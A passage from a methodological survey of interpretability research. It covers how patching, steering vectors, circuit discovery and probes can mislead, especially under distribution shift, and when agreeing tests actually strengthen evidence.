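A large average shift can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues tried another direction in GPT-2's main stream, the one that later attention heads were most sensitive to. The average shift was 111.5 per cent, but only 45.1 per cent of answers changed. This result contradicts their statement that an average above 100 per cent means the patch changes the answer more often than not. Some sentences probably shifted much more than others, which raised the average. If four sentences out of ten shift by 200 per cent and six by 50 per cent, the average is 110 per cent but only four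 answers change.

The trained direction in the MLP layer had an average shift of 46.7 per cent. For a typical sentence, that would reduce the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the model would still give the same answer. Wu and colleagues add that the measure can make a negligible change look large. A fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50 per cent. Counting changed answers avoids this problem but misses consistent partial effects. A paper should therefore report both the average shift and the number of changed answers, along with how much the effect varies between inputs.

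It also helps to look separately at inputs and locations that might behave differently. Elazar and colleagues learned more from comparing determiners with nouns than they could have from BERT's overall accuracy. Liu and Chen found that all the suspicious successes in Qwen2.5-7B came from edits at the last word of the prompt, so pooling the results across positions would have made the problem look smaller.

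Sometimes an intervention's effect depends on a condition that the researcher has not varied. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a context signal and a third answer, C. After the edit, a B input of kind 1 gives A if the signal is below 0.75 and C if it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the same input would give C only if the signal were above 1.25. A researcher who never raised the signal above 0.75 would see the edit succeed every time and miss the side effect. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts but accept that nobody can test them all.

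### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass the same test even when the network is tiny. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

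They then looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. There are several ways to compute XOR, for example:

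(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The researchers found 159 ways to place their two algorithms in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The total of 45,500 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many of the explanations may differ only in a minor detail, such as an extra neuron. The circuits also only had to pass a test of sufficiency. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires a causal reason for leaving out each component that isn't in the circuit. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed every interchange test.

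Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

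Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, possibly because it left the network fewer spare neurons. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model, so the problem could still be less severe there. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who believes it is to show why.

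They also consider the reply that a unique explanation is unnecessary if all the candidates predict and control the network equally well. This is fair for the behaviour already tested, but less reassuring for someone who wants to edit the network, because explanations that place the same step in different neurons imply different edits.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

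Two of the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. Suppose a network receives three digits but never adds them. There are only 1,000 possible inputs, so the map can identify each one from its activations and label it with the sum of the first two digits. When the researcher swaps in a different sum, the map can return an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher could then wrongly conclude from the test that the network adds the digits, when the map did the addition.

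This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task. On another task, flexible maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in untrained networks. An earlier study found that the first layer of a trained network matched the tested algorithms more easily than later layers did, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

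Requiring a linear map blocks this kind of matching and makes the test informative again. But this requirement assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests that they store some of it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear map may miss real structure and an unrestricted one will find structure everywhere. A linear map also does not protect against dormant pathways, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

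Untrained networks could serve as a control, much as random labels do for probes. Sutter and colleagues found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A researcher could therefore apply maps of the same complexity to a trained and an untrained network. If the trained network scored 90 per cent and the untrained one 20 per cent, the difference would be evidence that the trained network had learned something like the algorithm. If both scored 100 per cent, the trained network's score would not be evidence of this. The comparison does not show how complex the map should be, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide.

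### What more data of the same kind can reveal

More prompts from the same source are most useful for finding effects that vary between inputs. If an intervention has the opposite effect on 5 per cent of prompts, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them, while a sample of 200 will almost certainly include some. The researcher still has to look at individual prompts, because a larger sample only makes the average more precise. New prompts can also expose a direction that fits only its training examples. A larger sample of natural runs gives a better estimate of which activations are normal, but it does not show whether an unusual activation affects the conclusion.

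More data would not fix the remaining faults, because they are not sampling errors. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction in the MLP layer on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and it still had its effect. In their three-neuron network, the misleading patch works for every pair of inputs. Repeating an ablation a thousand times measures the fall in the score more precisely, but doesn't show whether later layers compensated for the ablation. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there is almost no further data to collect. A map that works for every input will also pass the test on any larger sample.

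Exposing these faults requires a different measurement or intervention, such as keeping later neurons in their natural range, recording how later layers respond, or running the same map on an untrained network. Exposing a fault that depends on context requires different inputs. In Grant and colleagues' extended network, the edit can produce answer C, but testing only prompts with a context signal below 0.75 will never show this.

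## Repeating interventions on shifted data

An intervention's effect may depend on conditions that stay the same across familiar inputs. Distribution shift can expose this dependence by changing those conditions. Researchers can observe how a network responds to the new inputs, repeat an earlier intervention on them, or do both. What they learn depends mostly on whether the new data separate features that used to occur together.

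### Two features that always agree

Suppose every training input has two features, a and b, which are either both 0 or both 1. Three networks learn different rules from these inputs:

| Rule for the output | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The networks agree on every training input, but on a shifted input with a = 1 and b = 0 they output 1, 0 and 0.5. If a researcher takes an input where both features are 0 and sets only a to 1 inside each network, the outputs are again 1, 0 and 0.5, because the edit creates the same combination.

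That combination is unfamiliar to the network whether it comes from an edit or a shifted input, so the usual worry about unnatural activations applies to both. A shifted input also has to pass through the early layers, which may fail to recognise a in an unfamiliar setting. The first network would then output 0 even though its rule is to follow a. An edit bypasses the early layers, but the researcher has to know how the network stores a separately from b.

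The researcher cannot get that knowledge from the training data. The average difference between inputs with a = 1 and inputs with a = 0 is also the average difference between inputs with b = 1 and inputs with b = 0. If the researcher adds this difference to an input where both features are 0, both become 1, and all three networks output 1. A researcher who believed the edit changed only a would conclude that a causes the output in every network, including the one that does not use a.

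### The same weights with a different effect

A fourth network uses a in one context and b in another:

output = (1 − c) × a + c × b

Here c is 0 in the first context and 1 in the second. Setting a to 1 when both features are 0 raises the output by 1 in the first context but does not change it in the second. A researcher who tested only the first context would get a result that is correct there but does not hold in the second.

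The weights are the same in both contexts, so the same complete internal state always leads to the same output probabilities. But the effect of a single feature can differ between contexts, because it depends on the rest of the state. If the two contexts are equally common, the average effect of a is 0.5, the same as in the network that outputs the mean, so we can tell the two networks apart only by measuring the effect in each context separately.

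*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. A model could use a counting rule, which checks whether a string has as many opening as closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which checks whether the brackets are properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, whereas a string such as "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, and on the unfamiliar ones most followed one rule or the other.

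A third group of models followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this test for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a component with no detectable effect on familiar data determined the answers on unfamiliar data.

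### When an effect carries over

Doctors face the same problem when they want to apply a trial result from one city to patients in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) develops a theory of transportability, which specifies when researchers can combine an experiment in one population with observations from another to work out the effect in the second. Pearl and Bareinboim criticize the older literature for mostly listing threats to such conclusions and rarely stating the assumptions that would justify them.

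In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they only need to reweight the results:

effect in New York = sum over ages of [ effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of that age in New York ]

For instance, if the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people, the average benefit is 14 points in a city where 20 per cent of people are older and 18 points where 40 per cent are.

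The same formula can be wrong for a different variable. Suppose nobody recorded age, but the researchers know each person's language skills, which tend to improve with age and do not affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers have better skills only because they acquire them earlier, the two cities have the same age distribution, so the result from Los Angeles carries over unchanged and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the unadjusted result is wrong. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so researchers need to know why the populations differ.

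Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal diagram with an extra arrow pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. A missing arrow means the mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. The effect is transportable if researchers can use the rules of causal calculus to rewrite it so that the differences between populations appear only in quantities they can observe without an experiment. If every variable has an extra arrow, the trial does not help.

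Joshi and colleagues point to this theory as the way to decide when findings about a network should carry over. A trained network is in one respect an easy case. As long as its weights stay fixed, the extra arrows point only to the inputs and never to the network's own computations. For the network that switches between a and b, the formula becomes

average effect of a = 1 × share of inputs in the first context + 0 × share in the second.

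If 90 per cent of the test prompts come from the first context, the average effect is 0.9. If only 10 per cent of prompts come from that context after release, the average effect falls to 0.1, and the researcher can calculate this without repeating the edit.

The calculation requires a measured effect for every context that occurs later. The researcher also has to record the context itself. Suppose English test prompts always belong to the first context and French ones to the second, so the tests give an effect of 1 for English and 0 for French. If half of the later English prompts belong to the second context, the effect for English falls to 0.5, because language was a proxy for the context, as language skill was for age.

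A variable that the edit changes has to be weighted differently. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a drug affects a blood marker, which in turn affects the disease. The correct weights are how often each marker value occurs under treatment, not how often it ordinarily occurs in the population. Likewise, a researcher who edits an early layer cannot treat a later layer's activation as a fixed part of the context.

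### Four ways to use shifted data

Four designs use shifted data to test the claim that a network relies on feature a. They exclude different rivals.

| Design | What it can exclude | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the network on shifted inputs | Rules that give other outputs on those inputs | The output does not follow a |
| Repeat an old intervention on shifted inputs | An effect limited to the original setting | The effect shrinks, disappears or reverses |
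| Intervene where a and b conflict | Reliance on b, and edits that change both features | Changing a does nothing, or changing b has an effect |
| Predict shifted behaviour from a mechanism found beforehand | Explanations adjusted to fit the new results | The prediction is no better than one that ignores the mechanism |

An output of 1 when a = 1 and b = 0 rules out the networks that follow b or the mean. It does not rule out the switching network in its first context, or a network that relies on another feature that changed along with a. It also does not show where in the network the feature acts.

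Repeating an intervention is a weaker test than it appears if the edit changes both features. Turning a and b on together raises the output from 0 to 1 in all four networks, and in both contexts of the switching network. The effect therefore replicates in every case, but this doesn't show that the output depends on a.

Intervening when the features conflict removes much of this ambiguity. When a = 1 and b = 0, turning a off lowers the output by 1 in the network that follows a and by 0.5 in the one that uses the mean, but doesn't change it in the one that follows b. The researcher can also check the edit by trying to turn a on when it is already on. This will change nothing if the edit affects only a, but if it also turns b on, it will change the output of any network that uses b. Repeating these steps in both contexts identifies the switching network.

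An intervention on shifted data can show that a feature has a causal role on the inputs tested, if the edit changes that feature and not its rival. Extending this conclusion to other inputs requires an assumption about which parts of the context matter. Making a prediction beforehand tests that assumption, but the prediction can also succeed because of something that only accompanies the mechanism.

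### Classifiers trained on ambiguous data

Features that are perfectly correlated in the training data are a practical problem for anyone building a classifier. In one series of experiments, researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. When they gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

They ran 1,326 such contests between pairs of 37 features, including tone, formality and whether a passage contains a lie. To predict the winners, they rated each feature's strength with a single number, like a chess rating. In pairs that weren't used to calculate the ratings, the stronger feature won 92.4 per cent of the time in fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5 per cent in probes. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so if lying happens to correlate with another feature in a lie detector's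 training data, the detector may well learn that feature instead.

A feature's strength depends partly on the experimental setup. The ratings for probes and fine-tuned classifiers were only weakly correlated, and naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned classifier follow it more but had little effect on the probe. In a few cases, the feature a model learned also depended on how the researchers paired the features. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while a model trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. A language model wrote nearly all of the passages, so the ratings may differ for natural text. These experiments show which feature a classifier follows when two conflict, but not what it does internally.

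Marks and colleagues add an intervention to this design. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then inspected the sparse autoencoder features that affected each classifier's answers and ablated those that looked irrelevant to profession. They ablated 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B.

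The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the person's profession, and how often the person's gender matched the one associated with that answer in training. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50 per cent on gender. The worst group is the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy.

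| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Chosen features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
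| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers had mostly learned gender. Ablating the chosen features removed almost all of this dependence, and ablating random features did nothing, so the chosen features had a causal role on these biographies. In Gemma, the ablation also removed something useful for predicting profession, because accuracy reached only 76.0 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original ambiguous biographies raised accuracy to 95.0 per cent without restoring the reliance on gender.

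The method, called SHIFT, may have succeeded partly because the task was easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler fix of deleting gender-related words and training a probe on the model's representations of the remaining words. This probe reached 92.7 per cent on unbiased data, compared with 89 per cent for a probe trained on unbiased data. These figures are for a different model, but they suggest that the task does not require deep features of the network. However, deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting features could reveal a correlation that nobody had suspected.

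It is also unclear whether SHIFT avoids using data that separate the two features. The training labels cannot separate them, but the researchers interpreted each autoencoder feature from examples in a large body of general text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. In *Hard DBIC*, an online discussion, a critic suggests that the interpretation works mostly because of such examples. One of the SHIFT researchers replies that they could probably have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, an expectation that an experiment could settle. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) has since extended the comparison to the larger Gemma-2-9B with a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

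### Steering on new prompts

Most evidence on repeated interventions comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made steering vectors for 40 data sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. They measured how much a model's preference for the target answer rose with the strength of steering. They then repeated the test after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

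Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. On average the effects were smaller on the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Rank correlation does not measure this drop, since it would be 1 even if every effect fell by half.

A weaker effect can also mean that the new prompts are harder to steer with any vector. Tan and colleagues therefore compare the old vector with one made from the new prompts:

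relative steerability = effect of the old vector on the new prompts / effect of a new vector on the new prompts

If the old vector has an effect of 0.6 and the new one has an effect of 1.2, the relative steerability is 0.5, and the old vector lacks something that a better one could include. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, although the correlation was weak. This is a problem in practice because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

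The averages also hide failures on familiar prompts. In several data sets, steering moved almost half the answers in the wrong direction. The effect often depended on whether the target answer was labeled A or B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when making the vectors.

Steering on familiar prompts tests only whether a direction works near the original activations. A direction can work there without representing the behaviour everywhere, because a small enough change to the input of any smooth function has a roughly proportional effect. New prompts test the stronger claim that one direction works throughout the network's range of activations.

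Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated the positive examples from the negative ones. Both properties can be measured before steering, so low values could serve as a warning that steering may be unreliable. Vectors made from seven styles of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

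More recent tests go beyond multiple choice. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing styles to summaries and emails. In both models tested, the vectors for second-person narrative and for text organised under headers carried over poorly, while the tweet-style vector had a much stronger effect than before. Although it is easy to mistake an unexpectedly strong effect for a success, it also means the prediction was wrong.

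Comparing the directions of steering vectors is not enough to tell whether an effect will carry over. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors intended to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge cues in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of four cues had cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.82, compared with about 0 for random directions. But a vector made from one data set also worked on others whose own vectors pointed in different directions. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different data sets were moderately similar, yet steering worked consistently on only one data set.

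Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used prompts that mixed examples of two conflicting tasks, giving opposites and translating into French, and ended with a word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49 per cent probability to the start of the French translation and 2 per cent to the opposite, "sweet".

One study compared two ways of choosing the attention heads from which to build a vector for opposites. The first was to use activation patching to find heads that affected the answer. The second was to find heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, regardless of the prompt's format. In each of the four models, the two methods shared at most four of their top 20 heads.

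| Source of the vector | Heads chosen by their effect | Heads chosen for similarity across formats |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French questions | Starts of French words for "sweet" +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The numbers are changes in probability, in percentage points. The vector from the heads chosen by their effect contained the format as well as the task, so it made the model answer in French or start a multiple-choice answer. Vectors from these heads generally had larger effects when the format matched, while those from the other heads had more consistent effects.

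The results of Opiełka and colleagues do not conflict with the idea that causal relations stay the same across environments, although the paper's title suggests they do. When they patched activations from one format into another, the same influential heads kept their causal role, but the information those heads carried changed with the format. A researcher can therefore identify the right component and still extract a vector that fails on new prompts.

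### Circuits on variants of a task

A circuit that explains one set of prompts may not explain another, even when people would call both the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants by disabling the rest of the model. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

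In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93, meaning that it preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The same circuit had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. By contrast, when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the circuit for each variant of the task also worked on the other variant in all nine pairs.

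A good score on mixed data does not solve the problem. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with the box task and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

All but 2 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it had mostly combined two mechanisms, much like the network that uses a in one context and b in another. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping prompts by which connections matter, then finding a circuit for each group and testing whether the circuits behave differently.

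A failed transfer does not prove that the model uses an entirely different mechanism, because these circuits contained only the most important 5 per cent of connections and a variant may need a few more. The overlap between circuits is not much help in deciding whether the mechanism differs. Circuits in pairs that failed in both directions shared a median of 45 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 54 per cent for pairs that succeeded in both.

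Whether a circuit should stay the same depends on the task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) studied how the model phi-1.5 evaluates logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" does not change the correct answer, but the model used a different circuit and reversed its prediction. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so a model that understands them should compute the answer differently.

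Researchers can also search for the circuit again on the shifted data to test whether different examples would have led them to the same explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) did this for image classes, using a method that leaves out components whose place in the circuit is uncertain. Its circuits generally overlapped more between the original and shifted images than those from standard methods, except on ImageNet-O, a set of unusual images where the results varied widely between classes.

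Sometimes an explanation fails on new data because the learned dictionary no longer fits that data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a limit on how much faithfulness a dictionary can lose. This limit rises in proportion to the change in the average products of activations. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, text from a different period caused the smallest loss, while text from another domain and adversarial text caused larger losses. If ablating a dictionary item has less effect on new data, the researcher should check how well the dictionary describes the new activations before concluding that the network has stopped using the feature.

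### Predicting errors from a mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, test whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs can predict where a model will go wrong on unfamiliar ones. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. To solve it, the model has to compare the price with each limit, and earlier research had found where Llama-3-8B-Instruct does something like this. Their main method has four steps:

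1. Use familiar prompts to find the part of the activations that holds the result of the comparison.
2. Record that part while the model answers a new prompt.
3. Copy it into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the copied activation produces the answer it should.

If the copied activation reliably controls the answer in other runs, the model has probably computed the comparison properly, so the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

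The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones in this task and in the earlier Mary and John task. The shifts were a change from dollars to lira and a change to names from another language. All probes used the same training method.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
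| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe at the causal variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Copying the causal variable | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both probes beat the method that copies the variable on familiar price questions, but fell far behind it after the currency changed. Across five tasks with two shifts each, copying was best in eight of the ten cases, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Copying did worse where they knew less about the mechanism. When one task required longer answers, for example, the model's confidence scored 0.931 and copying scored 0.860.

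Copying uses more information than a probe, since it requires a hypothesis about the task and several extra runs of the model. A fairer way to test whether causal variables are special is to use the same kind of probe on them and on the remaining activations. Averaged over the ten shifts, probes scored 0.78 on the causal variables and 0.68 on the remaining activations. The remaining activations gave the better score in three of the ten shifts, but by only about 0.01 in two of those. Probing at the causal variables therefore helps, but it does not account for all of copying's advantage.

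A variable can have a causal role without being useful for finding errors. Some early activations strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) reports that a score based on circuit alignment rose with the accuracy of whole image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of images, from photographs to sketches. This is still only a correlation between classifiers. In the largest test, accuracy ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, but a standard measure of activation similarity hardly varied. In another test, that measure stayed between about 0.70 and 0.88, and the link between the circuit score and accuracy was weakest for sketches, where the classifiers had similar accuracies.

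### Prediction without the expected cause

The bracket experiments are a counterexample to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only the features a model uses can reliably predict its behavior. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that attention patterns could predict, without any intervention, how bracket classifiers would treat unfamiliar strings. The later study of 270 models tested what those patterns do.

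Some attention heads respond to violations, which are positions where the string has so far had more closing than opening brackets, such as the third symbol of "())(". Li and colleagues looked for these heads using only familiar strings. Models that had them were more likely to reject unfamiliar strings that were not properly nested, so the presence of these heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule.

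They then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. On the unfamiliar strings, models with heads that always favoured violations got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped to implement it. Other heads favoured violations only when the string ended on one, which no unfamiliar string did. Models with these heads got better at applying the rule after the same change. These heads predicted the nesting rule about as well as the first kind did, but they interfered with it.

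This was barely detectable on familiar strings, where the ablation lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6 per cent. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The models may have had spare components that replaced the missing patterns on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A quarter of the heads of the second kind also switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar strings, so a description of a head based on familiar data could be wrong on unfamiliar data.

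Li and colleagues also trained 79 small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" One attention pattern again predicted which models would handle unfamiliar sentences correctly, but ablating it left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

These predictions required many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar data was already known. Nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large commercial model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be harder to apply to such models. Huang and colleagues instead predicted which of a single model's answers would be wrong, and the causal variables worked well for that task.

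A pattern that is only correlated with the nesting rule can be enough to tell which bracket classifier to trust, but it would mislead someone trying to improve one. For the second kind, the ablation suggests that strengthening the heads associated with correct behaviour would make the classifier worse.

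## When several tests of a feature agree

A claim about a feature often rests on several results. For example, a probe may detect the feature, a dictionary item may respond to the same inputs, and adding the feature's direction may change the network's behaviour. Together, these results are stronger evidence if no single mistake could have produced all of them.

### Four to one, twice

Suppose a test has an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if a claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. One positive result then favours the claim by 4 to 1. A second positive result multiplies this by

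P(second positive | first positive, claim true) / P(second positive | first positive, claim false)

If the tests are independent given each hypothesis, the second positive result also multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, bringing them to 16 to 1. If the second test only repeats the first, for example by running the same code on the same data, it is certain to be positive again whether or not the claim is true. The factor is then 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

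The words "given each hypothesis" matter because good tests of the same claim should not be independent overall. If the claim is as likely to be true as false, each test is positive half of the time, but both are positive in 34 per cent of cases, rather than the 25 per cent expected from independent tests, because a true claim makes both positive results likely. The correlation is a problem when it has some other cause.

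A claim can be false for several reasons. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is an 80 per cent chance that the network contains nothing like the feature and a 20 per cent chance that a confounder in the prompts imitates it. The test is positive 5 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, so the overall false positive rate is still 20 per cent. The same confounder can affect every test on those prompts.

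| Positive results | Ratio in favour of the claim |
|---|---|
| One test | 4 to 1 |
| Two tests on the same prompts | 4.9 to 1 |
| Ten tests on the same prompts | 5 to 1 |
| Two tests on the same prompts and one where the confounder is absent | 79 to 1 |

Repeating the test soon rules out luck but can never raise the ratio above 5 to 1, because positive results are as likely under the confounder as under the claim. A single test on different prompts raises the ratio far more.

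### What agreement is evidence for

Helgeson (2013), in *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements*, asks which hypothesis gains when two measurements agree. In the main example, someone weighs an object 20 times on each of two spring scales, and the readings on each scale have a variance of 1. One hypothesis is that both scales measure a single quantity. The other is that each measures a quantity of its own, and Helgeson gives each of these a normal prior distribution with a variance of 25 and the same mean. The observation is the difference between the two averages:

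variance of the difference, one quantity: 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1

variance of the difference, two quantities: 25 + 25 + 0.1 = 50.1

If the averages agree exactly, the evidence favours a single quantity by √(50.1/0.1), or about 22 to 1. If they differ by 0.5, the ratio falls to about 6.4 to 1, and if they differ by 1, the evidence is about 6.6 to 1 against a single quantity. Results from one scale alone cannot favour either hypothesis.

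So agreement first supports the claim that the two procedures measure the same thing. Greater confidence in the object's weight depends on accepting that claim. Helgeson counts measurements as independent if, under some competing hypothesis, they measure different things. That hypothesis can be a complete theory or just a suspicion that dust on a lens or a software fault produced one of the results.

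If a probe and a steering vector point in the same direction, this is evidence against each being an artefact of its own method. But a single confounder that affects both methods would produce the same agreement, so the agreement is not evidence that they have found the feature named in the claim.

Castellani writes in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* that a good argument from agreement is usually expected to have different starting points and varied, independent routes from them. Castellani also distinguishes robustness from consilience. Robustness means reaching one result in many ways, often deliberately, as when the physicist Jean Perrin reported thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Consilience needs fewer lines of evidence, but their agreement has to be unexpected.

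Castellani's example of consilience comes from early string theory, where three separate calculations all implied that spacetime has 26 dimensions. Their agreement persuaded physicists to take a very strange idea seriously. But all three calculations belonged to one theory of the strong nuclear force, so their agreement could not expose a fault in that theory. The theory failed as an account of the strong force, although physicists later reinterpreted it as a theory of all the forces.

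Most agreement in interpretability comes from tests designed to look for it, such as training a dictionary again to see whether the same items return. It would be closer to consilience if a direction found in chat requests also predicted errors in a task that nobody had in mind when choosing the direction.

### What each repetition leaves unchanged

Researchers can repeat a test with new prompts, a new training run, another network, another method or another kind of intervention. Each change can expose some errors but leaves others undetected.

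| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, from the same source | Chance patterns in the first sample | Confounders found throughout the source |
| Prompts, from another source | Confounders peculiar to the first source | Confounders common to both sources |
| Random seed of a probe or dictionary | Accidents of one training run | Faults in the data or the training method |
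| Network | Peculiarities of one network | Shortcuts that similar training data teach to both |
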